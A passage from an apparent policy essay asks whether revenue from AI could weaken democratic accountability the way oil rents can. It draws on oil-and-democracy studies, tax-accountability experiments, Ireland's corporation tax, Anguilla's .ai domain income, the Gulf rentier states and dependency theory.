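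The intervening years also fit the theory. Ten years after the peak, government revenue had fallen by about 10 per cent of GDP in the 27 countries with usable figures. Protests for democracy became more common and elections more competitive. Violent repression of opponents stayed about the same for the first decade and then fell sharply.

The estimates are imprecise because there are so few countries. The 9-point gain could plausibly be anything from about 3 to 15 points. Among countries that peaked after 1980, the larger producers gained about 20 points and the smaller ones about 14, but there were only six larger producers and the difference was not significant. Because production is measured per head, population growth can also produce a peak even if total output hasn't fallen. Andersen and colleagues checked for this and found no connection between population trends and the timing of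 the peaks.

Political upheaval is a more serious problem. Andersen and colleagues identified 13 countries where something else happened around the time of the peak, such as Gaddafi's coup in Libya or the Iran–Iraq war, and their main result held when they removed all 13. But that list leaves out Hungary, which had one of the largest gains. Hungary became democratic when communism collapsed across Eastern Europe, so falling oil production is unlikely to explain its gain.

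The gains are relative to other oil producers, which are a fairly undemocratic group. Compared with countries that had no oil, those whose oil peaked after 1980 lost ground until the peak and then roughly held their position. Declining oil seems to have stopped them from falling further behind, but they remained much less democratic than the rest of the world. This is still better evidence of cause and effect than a simple comparison of rich and poor oil states, because the exact year of a peak depends partly on geology and is hard to predict.

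### Does oil have the same effect everywhere?

Smith and Waldner accept that oil affects politics but doubt that its effect is the same everywhere. They place the curse overwhelmingly in the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and even there they suspect survivorship bias, the error of studying only the cases that lasted. After correcting for it in the small principalities along the peninsula's eastern shore, they no longer find evidence of a curse.

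Elsewhere the record since the early 1980s is mixed. Oil producers in Latin America became democratic. Most in Africa made some progress toward democracy, then stalled or slipped back. In Southeast Asia, some producers, such as Indonesia, became democracies, while others remained dictatorships. Smith and Waldner attribute the differences to the institutions and political alliances that each regime relied on, which oil had not entirely created. They think oil may even have helped new democracies survive in some regions.

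The figures that Andersen and Ross use give this some support. Of the 11 countries that produced more than $500 of oil per head in 1970, six were monarchies on the Arabian Peninsula, so one region accounts for much of the very low rate of democratisation among the biggest producers. But that region cannot explain the whole pattern, because Ross's review also counts Russia, Angola, Gabon, Brunei and Malaysia among the oil-rich countries that had made no transition to democracy by 2008. Between 1960 and 2008, no authoritarian country with a higher oil income per head than Mexico's successfully became democratic. And when Andersen and colleagues removed nine countries with extreme scores, including Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Oman, their estimate of what happens after an oil peak hardly changed.

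Smith and Waldner are right to object when people use a global average as a guide to a particular country. Their regional argument is less convincing as a reason to dismiss the resource curse altogether, because it doesn't explain why several large producers far from the Gulf also remained authoritarian.

### Can oil money weaken a democracy?

Many of the countries that now buy AI from abroad are democracies, so the evidence on dictatorships is only indirectly useful for them. Morrison (2009) argued in *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* that non-tax revenue stabilises both democracies and dictatorships. Dictatorships spend it on social programmes, while democracies use it to tax their elites less, which gives the elites less reason to want a different system.

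Thad Dunning made a related argument about Latin America, where wealth is very unequal and the rich have feared that voters would take their property. Oil revenue eases that fear because a government can spend more without taking as much from the rich. According to *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?*, Dunning found that the region's dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic than those without it. Terry Karl argued that oil was one reason Venezuela was a fairly stable democracy for decades.

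In a reanalysis that filled in missing data, Lall contradicted Morrison, finding that oil and other non-tax revenue prolonged dictatorships after 1980 but destabilised democracies. Other researchers find no effect on democracies. A smaller group finds that oil stabilises rich democracies with strong institutions and helps to break down poorer ones with weak institutions.

Part of the disagreement may come from what counts as stability. Ross reviews seven studies that each look at areas within one country, such as Brazil, India or the United States, and in all of them windfalls helped elected officials stay in office longer. Keeping the incumbent in power preserves a dictatorship, but in a democracy the same advantage could mean that voters are content or that elections have become less fair.

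In Brazil, when federal transfers to a municipality rose by 10 per cent, the corruption found by auditors rose by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the candidates for mayor were less educated. In another Brazilian study, municipalities with more oil revenue reported spending more on public services, but much of the money went missing. A third study, however, found that oil windfalls helped incumbents through only one election cycle. Voters in a working democracy may be slow to punish a government that wastes a windfall, but they can still remove it.

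### Which AI economies resemble oil states?

The record on oil revenue is a reasonable guide to what could happen where a government captures AI rent, whether from its own providers or from foreign ones. Windfall revenue tends to protect a government from pressure from its citizens, especially if the government is already authoritarian and the money keeps coming for years. An established democracy would start from a better position, though evidence from Brazil suggests it might still become more corrupt.

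An importing country that leaves the rent with foreign AI providers is more like the oil producers of the 1950s and 1960s, whose rent went largely to foreign companies. The comparison is loose, because those countries sold oil and this one buys AI, but it is the closest one in the oil record. Researchers find no political resource curse in that period. Oil states were as likely as others to become democratic, even though their governments were already collecting about half of oil profits in the early 1960s. At the oil prices of the time, even half of the profits was apparently too little to make a government independent of its people, so a modest tax on AI fees probably would not do so either.

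In countries whose oil ran down, governments lost revenue and citizens gained influence. If the government of a country that imports AI lost taxes on wages, it would also have to ask its people for more money, which could make it answer to them more. But the oil states had lost a windfall, and many of their people still had wages to tax. If AI had replaced much of a country's work, its people would have less money to give the government.

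## Do people demand more of a government that taxes them?

Oil states show that windfall revenue can protect a government from its citizens, but not how it does so. The AI forecast relies on the explanation that people watch how the government spends their money because they pay tax, and stop watching if they no longer pay. Political scientists long inferred this mainly from European history. Since about 2010, researchers have tested it on individuals in Congo, Indonesia, Ghana, Uganda and the United States. Their results conflict, partly because people do not always notice that they are paying tax.

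### What happened when tax collectors knocked on doors in Congo?

In 2016 a provincial government in the Democratic Republic of Congo began collecting property tax door to door in Kananga, a large city where the state had never asked most people for a formal tax. A lottery decided which of 356 neighbourhoods the collectors would visit first. They registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the house, asked for the money and gave payers a printed receipt. Owners in the other neighbourhoods were still required to pay at the tax ministry, but almost none did. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, compared the two groups.

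The collectors got 11.6 per cent of owners to pay, against 0.1 per cent elsewhere. Weigel then worked with the government to give people two ways to express their views. They could attend one of five public meetings that the finance minister held on tax and spending, or drop an anonymous evaluation of the government in a locked box downtown. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in motorcycle-taxi fares and lost time. In the untaxed neighbourhoods, 16 per cent of people did at least one of the two. The tax campaign raised participation by 5 percentage points, or almost a third. On average eight months had passed since the tax collection, and Weigel found no sign that the effect was fading.

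Most speakers at the tax meetings wanted better services or more say in return for paying. One complained that erosion was threatening the neighbourhood while the government did nothing, "so why should we pay?" Only 12 per cent of the questions were about how the tax worked, and people in taxed neighbourhoods also returned more evaluation forms, which did not mention tax. Both findings suggest that people were not taking part only to learn about the tax.

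Paying the tax does not seem to have made people take part. Within the taxed neighbourhoods, those who had paid were no more likely to take part than those who hadn't, but people on the tax register were more likely to. Weigel thinks bargaining fits this pattern best. A registered owner who has not yet paid can refuse to pay until the government offers something in return. Bargaining does not explain why some people who had already paid also took part.

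The campaign may also have changed what people thought the government could do. Residents came to believe that it knew more about taxpayers, collected more money and lost less of it on the way, so they may have expected a complaint to achieve more. This explanation fits the larger effect in neighbourhoods that had seen little of the state before, but it doesn't fit the finding that people who had several visits from collectors took part no more than people who had one.

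Which explanation is right matters for the AI forecast. If people bargain by threatening not to pay a tax, those who no longer owe it lose bargaining power, though employees whose employers deduct the tax never had that power. If people instead demand more when they see that their government is capable, citizens of rich countries already know what their governments can do and would still know it if taxes on wages fell.

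The Kananga experiment also shows only what happens when taxation begins, while the forecast is about what happens when it ends. None of the experiments, including Weigel's, removed a tax that people had paid for years. People used to judging a government as taxpayers might go on doing so for a long time.

### Does a small tax make people watch the budget?

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, had already run a similar, smaller experiment in Blora, a fairly poor farming district in Indonesia. Blora relies mostly on transfers from the central government and was expecting oil and gas money. In the months before a local election in 2010, canvassers visited 1,863 adults at home. They paid one group 14,000 rupiah, about $1.40, and took back 4,000 as a simulated tax for the district government. They paid the other group 10,000, took nothing back, and stressed that most of the district's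 revenue came from transfers and natural resources. Both groups kept 10,000 rupiah and saw a district budget of the same size.

The experiment was part of Paler's doctoral thesis, *How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (2012). She reported that the tax made people 5 percentage points more likely to be willing to monitor the budget and 6 points more likely to send the district head a postcard saying they were dissatisfied. It did not make them more likely to send a postcard overall. Paler attributed the effects to a change in people's beliefs about how much of the budget came from taxes, which made it feel more like their own money.

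Canvassers also showed some participants that only about 30 per cent of the budget went on programmes and services for citizens. The share who thought the government was doing worse than they had believed rose by 44 percentage points, with similar increases in the windfall and taxed groups. The information did not prompt more political action among the taxed than among the others. People who had paid nothing still minded about misspent money once they knew about it, and the information had a much larger effect on opinions than the tax had on behaviour.

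In 2022, Loomas and colleagues reran Paler's analysis with her data and code. They reproduced three of eight claims precisely and four approximately. An online catalogue of replications lists the attempt as a failure, apparently because they did not reproduce the remaining claim even approximately. That label is too harsh, since the check mostly confirmed her calculations. But rerunning old data cannot show whether other people would react the same way.

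### Is it the earning or the losing that matters?

A tax on wages takes money that people have worked for and, in some systems, have already held. In *Accountability and taxation* (2023), Sjursen, an economist at the Chr. Michelsen Institute in Norway, tried to separate the effect of earning money from the effect of holding it. Sjursen recruited Americans online and paired each "citizen" with a "leader". Both spent five minutes sorting pictures and ended up with a dollar each. The leader also controlled a common fund of two dollars. Whatever the leader invested grew by half and was split equally between them, and the leader kept the rest. The citizen could pay five cents to take fifty cents from a leader who had invested too little.

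The two dollars came from a different source in each of four versions. In one, they were a windfall that went straight to the leader. In another, the pair's work produced the money but the pair never received it, which Sjursen compares to income tax that employers withhold. In a third, each player received an unearned dollar and then lost it in tax. In the last, each player earned two dollars and paid one in tax, as people do when they settle their tax bill after receiving their income.

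| Source of the common fund | Nearest real case | Citizens' willingness to punish, compared with a windfall |
|---|---|---|
| Earned, never held | Income tax that employers withhold | +0.04 standard deviations (p = 0.72) |
| Held, not earned | Windfall that the state hands out and partly taxes back | +0.13 (p = 0.27) |
| Earned and held | Income tax that people pay afterwards | +0.19 (p = 0.058) |

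Citizens who had earned the money and then paid it in tax were the strictest. The highest investment they would still punish averaged 37 per cent of the fund, compared with 30 per cent when the fund was a windfall. Sjursen concludes that citizens must both earn the money and hold it for the effect to appear, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion implies. Even the largest effect narrowly meets or misses statistical significance, depending on which of the usual standards is used, and with 739 citizens the experiment was too small to distinguish an effect of 0.13 from one of 0.19.

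An earlier game in Uganda suggests that losing money they have held may be enough to make people demand more of a government. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) argues that people feel a loss more keenly than a missed gain of the same size. When a corrupt official wastes public money, they experience a loss if it came from their taxes, but only a missed gain if it came from oil. In the game, players who were taxed on money they had not earned were still significantly more willing to punish their leaders than players who had paid no tax. Measured as a share of the fund, the gap was close to the one Sjursen found for unearned money.

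Sjursen found that the tax made citizens stricter in every group she compared except people without full-time jobs. She compared several groups, so this exception could be chance, but people without full-time jobs are the ones the AI forecast is about. Leaders were no more generous when the money came from tax. This may be because there was only one anonymous round, so they had no chance to learn what citizens would tolerate.

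### Why did Ghanaians and Ugandans treat all public money alike?

The largest of these experiments found no such effect. For *On Revenues and Accountability* (2018), De la Cuesta, Milner and colleagues interviewed broadly representative samples of 3,653 people in Ghana and 3,186 in Uganda. Interviewers told people that their government would soon receive a large sum, the same for everyone in that country, and randomly varied whether it would come from taxes on wages and purchases, newly discovered oil or foreign aid. A fourth group heard about aid that would go to non-governmental organisations instead. People could then sign a petition for an independent agency to track the money, text their member of parliament, or donate part of their interview fee to a watchdog group.

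*Oil and Aid Revenue Produce Equal Demands for Accountability as Taxes* (2019) found that Ghanaians and Ugandans were no more likely to demand accountability when government revenue came from taxes than when it came from oil or aid. Slightly more than half signed a petition in their own name, and 48 per cent of Ghanaians and 58 per cent of Ugandans gave money. About 500 current and former members of parliament also saw no difference between the three revenue sources.

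One objection to the experiment is that hearing a sentence about future taxes is a poor substitute for being taxed. Nobody lost any money or met a collector, and people who heard about taxes were more likely than the others to forget where the money was coming from. De la Cuesta and colleagues answer that the result was the same among those who remembered, and that Ugandans did react differently when the money bypassed their government. This shows that people were listening, but not that hearing about a tax is much like paying one. In Kananga, Blora and the laboratory games, by contrast, people either lost money or had someone ask them for it.

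One of the draft's two further explanations is that most tax in such countries comes through value-added tax, which shops include in their prices, so people may not realise how much they pay. This cannot be the full explanation, because people who paid income tax reacted no differently. But de la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues (2020) later found support for it. Across countries, they found that taxation is associated with more accountable government mainly where the taxes are direct, meaning that people pay them on their own income or property. In experiments in Uganda, hidden indirect taxes gave people only a limited sense that the budget belonged to them. Indirect taxes now make up most of the world's tax revenue, so the link between taxation and accountability may already be weaker than one would expect from history.

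The other explanation is that people think of oil and aid as theirs too. *Owning It* (2022) reports experiments in both countries in which a stronger sense of ownership made people put more pressure on leaders, whatever the source of the money. Simple interventions could strengthen that sense enough for people to demand as much over oil and aid as over taxes. In *Public Resources and Accountability*, a study of Peruvian districts that receive mining fees, Alvarado, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) similarly take recent research to suggest that the source of revenue may matter less than how people expect the government to use it.

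If people can come to regard oil money as their own, they might come to see revenue from a tax on foreign AI companies the same way. That revenue would then give the government less freedom from public demands than the analogy with oil implies.

### Do local governments waste money that nobody paid in tax?

Citizens may ask for more without getting it, so how governments behave also matters. Sjursen cites two studies that compare local tax revenue with windfalls. In Colombia, Luis Martínez found that oil windfalls improved public services much less than increases in tax revenue did. In Brazil, Lucie Gadenne found no improvement from windfall grants from the central government. These findings fit the Brazilian evidence that transfers led to more corruption. The studies also have an advantage over comparisons between countries, because the local governments in each study share the same laws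 and national politics.

But neither result shows that taxpayers were more demanding. Voters might have some idea of what the town takes from them in tax but little idea of what it receives from an oil company or the capital, so a mayor with a windfall can steal more and still please them. If so, the remedy is to publish the accounts, which fits what happened in Blora when canvassers showed people the district's spending.

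Windfalls could also make officials lose interest in taxpayers. For *Do Bureaucrats Contribute to the Resource Curse?*, Sigman, Harris and colleagues surveyed more than 3,000 central government employees in Ghana and Uganda, first telling some of them about an increase in oil revenue. They asked how important it was to respond to taxpayers, and whether it was acceptable to use public money for political or private ends. The news made no difference in Uganda, but in Ghana it weakened only the commitment to taxpayers, mainly among poorly paid officials without political connections. Sigman and colleagues suspect that these officials expected to see none of the oil money and resented it. The survey measured attitudes rather than conduct, and Uganda had not yet pumped any oil, so the results are weak evidence about a civil service that has lived on windfalls for decades.

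### Who would still notice paying?

AI could shrink a country's revenue from wage taxes, and the government could make up the loss with consumption taxes or a levy on foreign providers. In many countries, employers deduct wage taxes before workers see the money, and workers may never see the employer's own contribution. Taxes of this kind had the smallest estimated effect in Sjursen's game, though the estimate is imprecise and a payslip at least reminds workers of the deduction. But if withheld taxes do little to make people watch the government, losing them would not reduce public scrutiny much.

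A worker who loses a job to AI would still pay consumption tax, though mostly without noticing. Shifting from wage taxes to value-added tax would therefore probably replace a tax people half notice with one they hardly notice. People might notice a consumption tax more if shops added it visibly at the till.

Hardly anyone would notice a levy on providers. Firms that buy AI might see it on their bills, and their customers might pay part of it through higher prices, but to most voters it would look like an oil royalty. Studies differ on whether voters demand less of a government funded this way. Paler found that people in Blora who heard that their district lived on outside money were somewhat less inclined to monitor it. De la Cuesta and colleagues found that about half the population in Ghana and Uganda took action over oil revenue anyway.

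Homeowners who pay property tax, and self-employed people who settle their own tax bills, would still notice what they pay. A government that loses wage taxes and fails to collect from foreign providers would have to raise more from these two groups, and the evidence from Kananga suggests they would ask for more in return. They might not ask for what other people need, though. In a country where AI had taken many jobs, the people with a visible tax bill would tend to be those with property or a business, while tenants living on benefits would pay tax mainly through prices. Sjursen recommends taxing even people from whom it is hardly worth collecting, so that every group has a reason to hold the government to account. But collecting a little from everyone after they have been paid would be expensive, and more people would evade it.

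The effects in these experiments are small compared with the change the forecast describes. In Kananga and Blora, a tax affected only about one person in twenty. Even if that effect disappeared entirely, most of the people who now hold governments to account would still do so. The experiments don't show whether a government that no longer needed those people's money would listen to them. Weigel measured attendance at the meetings but didn't measure whether the province repaired the roads.

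## What happened in places that already live on foreign technology money or foreign labour?

The tax experiments followed people for months at most, but Ireland, Anguilla and the Gulf monarchies have lived with unusual sources of money or labour for years, in the Gulf's case for generations. Ireland taxes the profits of a few American companies, Anguilla sells web addresses to the AI industry, and Gulf citizens live in economies where foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Each has part of the arrangement the forecast describes, though none has replaced its workers with AI.

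### Ireland's corporation tax

Ireland collected €32.9 billion in corporation tax in 2025, almost a third of all its tax revenue. The Revenue Commissioners' *Corporation Tax* (2026) reports that foreign-owned multinationals paid 87 per cent of it and the ten largest corporate groups paid 59 per cent. Both figures exclude a one-off payment from Apple. Cronin (2026), in *More concentration, more risk*, estimates that three groups paid 46 per cent of the 2024 total, or about €13 billion. The estimate is rough because the groups publish little about their Irish subsidiaries. Cronin, who works for the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council, the official budget watchdog, does not identify the groups, but the Irish Times' *US firms Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly paid almost 50%* (2026) names them.

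Much of this money resembles rent from abroad. The companies use Ireland as a base for sales across Europe and beyond, so most of their customers are foreign, and the work takes few people. *More than corporation tax* (Cronin, 2026) gives a figure of around 39,000 employees for the ten largest corporation taxpayers. Those companies paid €18.6 billion in corporation tax in 2025 and €2.3 billion in payroll taxes. If AI replaced all their Irish employees and profits didn't fall, the treasury would still collect about 89% of the combined total.

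Ireland already depends on companies about as much as Norway depends on oil, judged by the warning sign in *The Intelligence Curse*, but it is still far from resembling Beblawi's oil states. In 2024, corporation tax supplied about 24 per cent of Ireland's combined revenue from tax and social insurance, while income tax and social insurance supplied 46 per cent. The Irish government therefore cannot do without its workers' taxes, although it can spend a good deal more than they pay.

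Ireland's government relies on corporation tax that may not last. The Department of Finance treats about €20 billion of this year's receipts as windfall. Without that money, the government would run a deficit of €11.3 billion in 2026, rising to almost €21 billion by 2030, according to the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council's *Fiscal Assessment Report* (2026). Unemployment is about 5 per cent, a level at which a government would normally be saving. The government also finds it hard to keep spending to plan. Overruns account for €6.8 billion of the €22.4 billion increase in spending since the 2024 budget.

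In 2024 Ireland set up two savings funds with much the same purpose as Norway's oil fund: the Future Ireland Fund, for the costs of an ageing population, and the Infrastructure, Climate and Nature Fund, for investment. But a fund only adds to savings if the government runs a surplus to fill it. The planned surpluses fall from about a third of corporation tax in 2025 to 4 per cent in 2029, so the government will borrow to make some of its contributions, according to the Council's report, *When savings means borrowing*. The state's finances should still improve, because the funds' assets are set to grow faster than government debt.

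In December 2025 the Council told a parliamentary committee that the government's plans were "risky" and "a marked shift in policy" (The Irish Times, *Plan to save just 15% of corporation tax windfall next year*, 2025). The finance minister, Simon Harris, published a reply within a week. Bloomberg Tax's *Irish Finance Minister Reassures Watchdog of Corporate Tax Plan* (2025) quotes him defending the large budget as a way to move off temporary measures and pay for infrastructure. The next budget changed little. In October 2026 the Council estimated that the government planned to spend about €6 of every €7 it collected in corporation tax (The Irish Times, *Budget puts public finances on worse trajectory, watchdog warns*, 2026).

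So far, the people who warned of a crash have been wrong about the timing. Ireland's corporation tax receipts reached €10.8 billion in November 2026, up from €10 billion a year earlier. The Irish Times' *Corporate tax surges to €10.8bn* (2026) attributes the rise partly to a top-up tax that brings large companies to a minimum rate of 15 per cent, and partly to strong technology earnings.

The Irish government spends the windfall on public services, and its watchdog complains that it spends too much. Parliament questions ministers about the money, and the press reports the arguments. This is not the neglect that Drago and Laine predict. Voters kept the two largest governing parties in power in November 2024, which fits the finding that windfalls help incumbents, though one election could have many explanations. But like the Gulf states Beblawi described, Ireland has a government that can commit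 to spending without asking most voters to pay for it.

The tax system has shifted in that direction too. Excluding the windfall, tax revenue has fallen to a share of national income that is low by Irish standards, mainly because consumption taxes bring in relatively less. The best-paid fifth of employees pay 76 per cent of the income tax and universal social charge that employers deduct. The Council does not attribute either fact to the windfall, but the windfall has let governments delay addressing them.

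I expect the companies to gain influence as the state comes to rely on them, and Ireland's dispute over Apple's taxes is one sign of this. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Although the money was owed to Ireland, its government fought the order alongside the company until it lost in the EU's highest court in 2024. The government said it was defending its right to run its own tax system, but it also had a reputation with investors to protect.

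Because Ireland relies on these companies, its revenue also depends on decisions made abroad. Cronin points out that changes in American tax or trade policy could affect where the companies locate their business, and that the two technology groups are investing heavily in AI without knowing whether it will be profitable.

Most importing countries could not copy Ireland. Ireland taxes profits that multinationals make from customers in many other countries, whereas an importing country would be trying to tax what providers earn from its own firms and households. Only a few countries can serve as the base where multinationals report their profits, and some of the tax Ireland collects might otherwise have gone to other governments.

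### Anguilla's web addresses

Anguilla, a British territory of about 15,000 people in the Caribbean, controls the .ai internet domain. For nearly three decades the domain rarely brought in more than 5 per cent of government revenue, according to UWI Five Islands' *Anguilla strikes digital gold*. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, many companies wanted an .ai address. Anguilla Focus gives the revenue figures in Eastern Caribbean dollars, which are fixed at 2.70 to the US dollar, in *.ai domain surge brings EC$230m windfall to Anguilla in 2025* and its report on the first half of 2026, *.ai revenue on course to surpass 2025*.

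| Period | .ai revenue (EC$) | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 86.8 million | 32 million |
| 2024 | 104.3 million | 39 million |
| 2025 | 230.5 million | 85 million |
| January–June 2026 | 196.8 million | 73 million |

Anguilla's technology minister expected the .ai domain to supply nearly half of government revenue in 2025. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the domain will bring in almost as much as the EC$398 million that the Government of Anguilla (2026) budgeted for the year's day-to-day spending. The domain's 2025 revenue came to about US$5,700 per resident. By comparison, Andersen and Ross used a threshold of $500 per person, in 2007 dollars, to count a country among the biggest oil producers.

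Anguilla's registry income is the purest rent of the three cases. Foreigners pay it, the government receives it, and hardly anyone on the island works for it. An American company, Identity Digital, runs the registry. Anguilla still does not meet Beblawi's definition, because most islanders earn their living from tourism and other ordinary work.

PYMNTS's *The AI Boom Is Funding a Caribbean Island* reports that the government plans to use the money for a bigger airport, new roads, health services and tax relief. The ministry responsible for infrastructure, utilities and housing gets more than half of the EC$233 million capital budget for 2026. Of these plans, tax relief is the most directly relevant to the forecast.

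Anguillians have not become passive yet. In February 2025, when the money was already coming in, they voted the governing party out, and the new premier used the *2026 Budget Address* (2025) to thank them for their trust. This is weak evidence against the idea that windfalls entrench incumbents, because the boom was only about two years old, which may be too short for a windfall to protect a government. Britain also appoints the island's governor and supervises its finances, which limits what any premier could do with the money.

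Events unrelated to Anguilla could reduce its income from .ai domains. In 2026 President Trump tried to rename artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Anguilla reported no harm to its business, according to Raw Story's *New numbers from tiny Caribbean island reveal Trump's latest rebrand* (2026). But CircleID's *.si Registrations Overtake .ai as AI-Related Domain Demand Shifts* describes a third-quarter surge in short-term registrations of Slovenia's .si, which matches the initials of "super intelligence".

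Anguilla is only a partial guide to AI automation. Its government gained AI money from web addresses, which don't replace workers, so its people kept their jobs and went on paying their usual taxes.

### Who does the work in the Gulf?

The Gulf monarchies are the nearest thing to a test of what happens to citizens whose labour the private economy does not need. In *The Wages of Oil*, Herb (2014) calls Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates "extreme rentiers". The vast majority of wage-earning citizens there have government jobs, at high salaries that the government sets. Foreigners do the private-sector work at market wages. They make up roughly nine in ten workers in Qatar and the Emirates and about eight in ten in Kuwait.

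Foreign workers in the Gulf send much of their pay abroad, where AI fees would also go. The International Organization for Migration put remittances from Saudi Arabia at about $39 billion in 2022 and those from Kuwait at about $18 billion, close to a tenth of Kuwait's GDP. The Gulf states can afford these outflows because they earn money from oil exports. Foreign labour is also cheap because workers from many poor countries compete for the jobs, so their wages contain little rent. The closest AI equivalent is the cheap service in the earlier example.

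Citizens in these countries did not fall into poverty when foreigners took over private-sector jobs. Their governments gave them salaries, free health care and education, and help with housing. But the governments had oil money before the foreigners arrived, and used it to hire many of them. A country that loses jobs to foreign AI would need another source of money for such support.

### Why did Kuwait and the Emirates diverge?

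Kuwait and the Emirates both have a lot of oil, few citizens and many foreign workers, but their politics developed differently. When Herb was writing, Kuwait had the most influential parliament of any Gulf monarchy, while the Emirates had no elected body with comparable power. By then, Dubai had become a global business centre.

Herb's explanation is based on what ordinary citizens gain when business does well. In most capitalist countries they gain jobs, and the government gains taxes to spend on them, so even a party hostile to business has reasons not to ruin it. In the extreme rentiers, firms hire mostly foreigners and pay little tax, while citizens' salaries come from oil. A new hotel or factory brings most citizens crowded roads and more foreigners, but very little income. Citizens and business owners therefore want different things from the state.

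Who benefits depends on political institutions. Kuwaiti voters, most of them on the government payroll, elected members of parliament who pressed for higher salaries and benefits and often blocked projects that would have enriched merchants. The ruling families of the Emirates faced no such parliament. They owned land and companies themselves, so they profited from growth and brought in as many foreigners as that growth required, until citizens were a small minority.

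Oil cannot explain why only Kuwait had a strong parliament, since both countries had oil. Herb traces the difference largely to Iraq, which claimed Kuwait when the country became independent in 1961. The ruler, Abdullah al-Salim, needed support at home and recognition abroad, so he agreed to a constitution with an elected assembly. Later rulers suspended the assembly in 1976 and 1986. It returned after Iraq invaded in 1990, when the ruling family again needed its citizens and foreign allies, and at the time the return seemed permanent.

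Dubai had much less oil than Kuwait and so had more reason to build other businesses, which weakens the comparison. Abu Dhabi, the Emirates' main oil producer, is a fairer match for Kuwait. Like Dubai, it grew quickly under rulers who answered to no parliament, which supports Herb's argument, though two or three small monarchies are too few to settle the question.

If Herb is right, people can keep political power after the private economy stops needing their work. For decades, Kuwaitis had a real say in how their government spent its money, and they used it to claim a larger share. Their demands resemble the constant lobbying that Duvenaud expects under a basic income. Kuwait's experience also suggests that voters who get nothing from economic growth may vote against it, a risk that the AI forecasts rarely mention.

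The Gulf's foreign workers fit the forecast even less well. The Gulf economies could not function without them, yet they have almost no political influence because they cannot vote, employers can replace them one at a time, and the state can deport them. Kuwaitis, by contrast, did not immediately lose their power when their labour became unnecessary.

Kuwait's later history is less reassuring. In May 2024 the emir dissolved the assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens who lived on state salaries had little economic leverage to resist him, which is roughly what Drago and Laine would predict. The earlier suspensions ended when the rulers had some reason to want their citizens' support, as they did when Iraq invaded in 1990.

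An established democracy that imports AI would start with firmer institutions than Kuwait's, where the ruler could always dissolve the assembly. It would also lack the oil money that Kuwaitis could argue over.

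## What does dependency theory predict for countries that pay the rent?

A country that buys AI from foreign companies without taxing them sends money abroad, whereas Ireland, Anguilla and the Gulf monarchies received it. Dependency theorists studied countries in roughly that position, mostly in Latin America, that sold coffee or copper and bought machinery. They agreed that rich countries benefited more from this trade, but disagreed about how this happened and whether a dependent country could still grow, so their theories lead to different forecasts for an importing country.

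### Who keeps the gains from better technology?

The Argentine economist Raúl Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, disputed a standard argument for free trade, which is that a country that grows coffee doesn't need factories. As factories elsewhere become more productive, their goods are supposed to get cheaper, and coffee growers share in the progress by buying them. Prebisch accepted the logic but thought prices had not behaved that way. Productivity had grown faster in industry than in farming and mining, so manufactured goods should have become relatively cheaper. Yet in British trade figures, a given quantity of raw materials bought 36 per cent fewer manufactured goods in 1936–38 than in 1876–80. The terms of trade, meaning the price of a country's exports relative to its imports, had worsened for raw-material exporters.

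Prebisch illustrated the problem with an invented example in which productivity rises by 20 per cent on farms and 60 per cent in factories. If prices fall in step with costs, farmers and industrial producers can both buy 40 per cent more finished goods than before. If instead industrial incomes rise by 80 per cent, while farm incomes rise only as much as farm productivity, farmers can buy 12 per cent more and industrial producers 68 per cent more.

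He thought booms and slumps produced this result by leaving raw-material exporters further behind with each cycle. In a boom, industrial employers compete for workers and unions win higher wages. In the slump that follows, those workers resist pay cuts, so the pressure to cut incomes shifts to the raw-material exporters, whose workers are mostly unorganised.

Hans Singer, an economist at the United Nations, reached a similar conclusion in *The Distribution of Gains between Investing and Borrowing Countries* (1950). He added that a foreign-owned mine or plantation was hardly part of the local economy, because the profits and much of the further business it created went to the investors' country. A foreign AI service may be even less connected to the economy it serves, since it need not employ anyone there.

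Prebisch wanted Latin America to industrialise while continuing to trade and accept foreign investment. That required a government willing to back manufacturers even when landowners who exported crops objected. He also considered organised workers important, since industrial countries kept their gains partly because their workers could defend a pay rise. AI providers employ few people, so gains that stay in their home countries might go mostly to shareholders and a few researchers.

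### Does dependence stop growth?

*Raul Prebisch and the Origins of the Doctrine of Unequal Exchange* traces Prebisch's influence on several more radical writers, including Andre Gunder Frank, who was less hopeful about trade. In *The Development of Underdevelopment*, Frank (1966) argued that rich countries "were never underdeveloped, though they may have been undeveloped". They had once been poor, but no richer country had shaped their economies to suit itself. Frank thought Latin America was poor because of its ties to richer economies, and that closer ties would make matters worse.

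Frank described a chain in which foreign centres draw wealth from a country's main cities, which in turn draw it from the provinces. In Brazil, the Northeast and the interior of Minas Gerais each boomed on exports, then sank into poverty when demand or output fell. São Paulo built its industry during the two world wars and the Depression, when foreign competition was weaker. Frank predicted that even São Paulo would not escape this pattern, because foreign capital was gaining control of its industry. He later argued that only a revolution could cut these ties, because local business owners lived off them and would never do so themselves.

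In *Dependency and Development in Latin America* (1969), Fernando Henrique Cardoso and Enzo Faletto argued that a country could still industrialise while foreigners controlled the technology and much of the capital. In their account, foreign companies had begun to build factories in the region to sell to local customers, so these companies now gained when the local economy grew. They also argued that foreign interests gain political influence through local groups that share them, rather than simply dictating a country's politics from outside, so the outcome depends on which local groups win power.

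Peter Evans studied such a coalition in *Dependent Development* (1979). In Brazil under military rule, state companies, large local firms and multinationals invested together and bargained over who would do what. The state became stronger because both sets of private investors needed it. Most Brazilians had little say in the arrangement, and the government held down wages.

A similar coalition around AI might include a ministry, a local telecoms company and a foreign provider. The ministry would get better services, and the telecoms company would earn a margin by reselling the model. Both would then have reasons to oppose a tax on the provider, even if most voters wanted one. Citizens' taxes would still fund the government, but it would also need its partners' goodwill.

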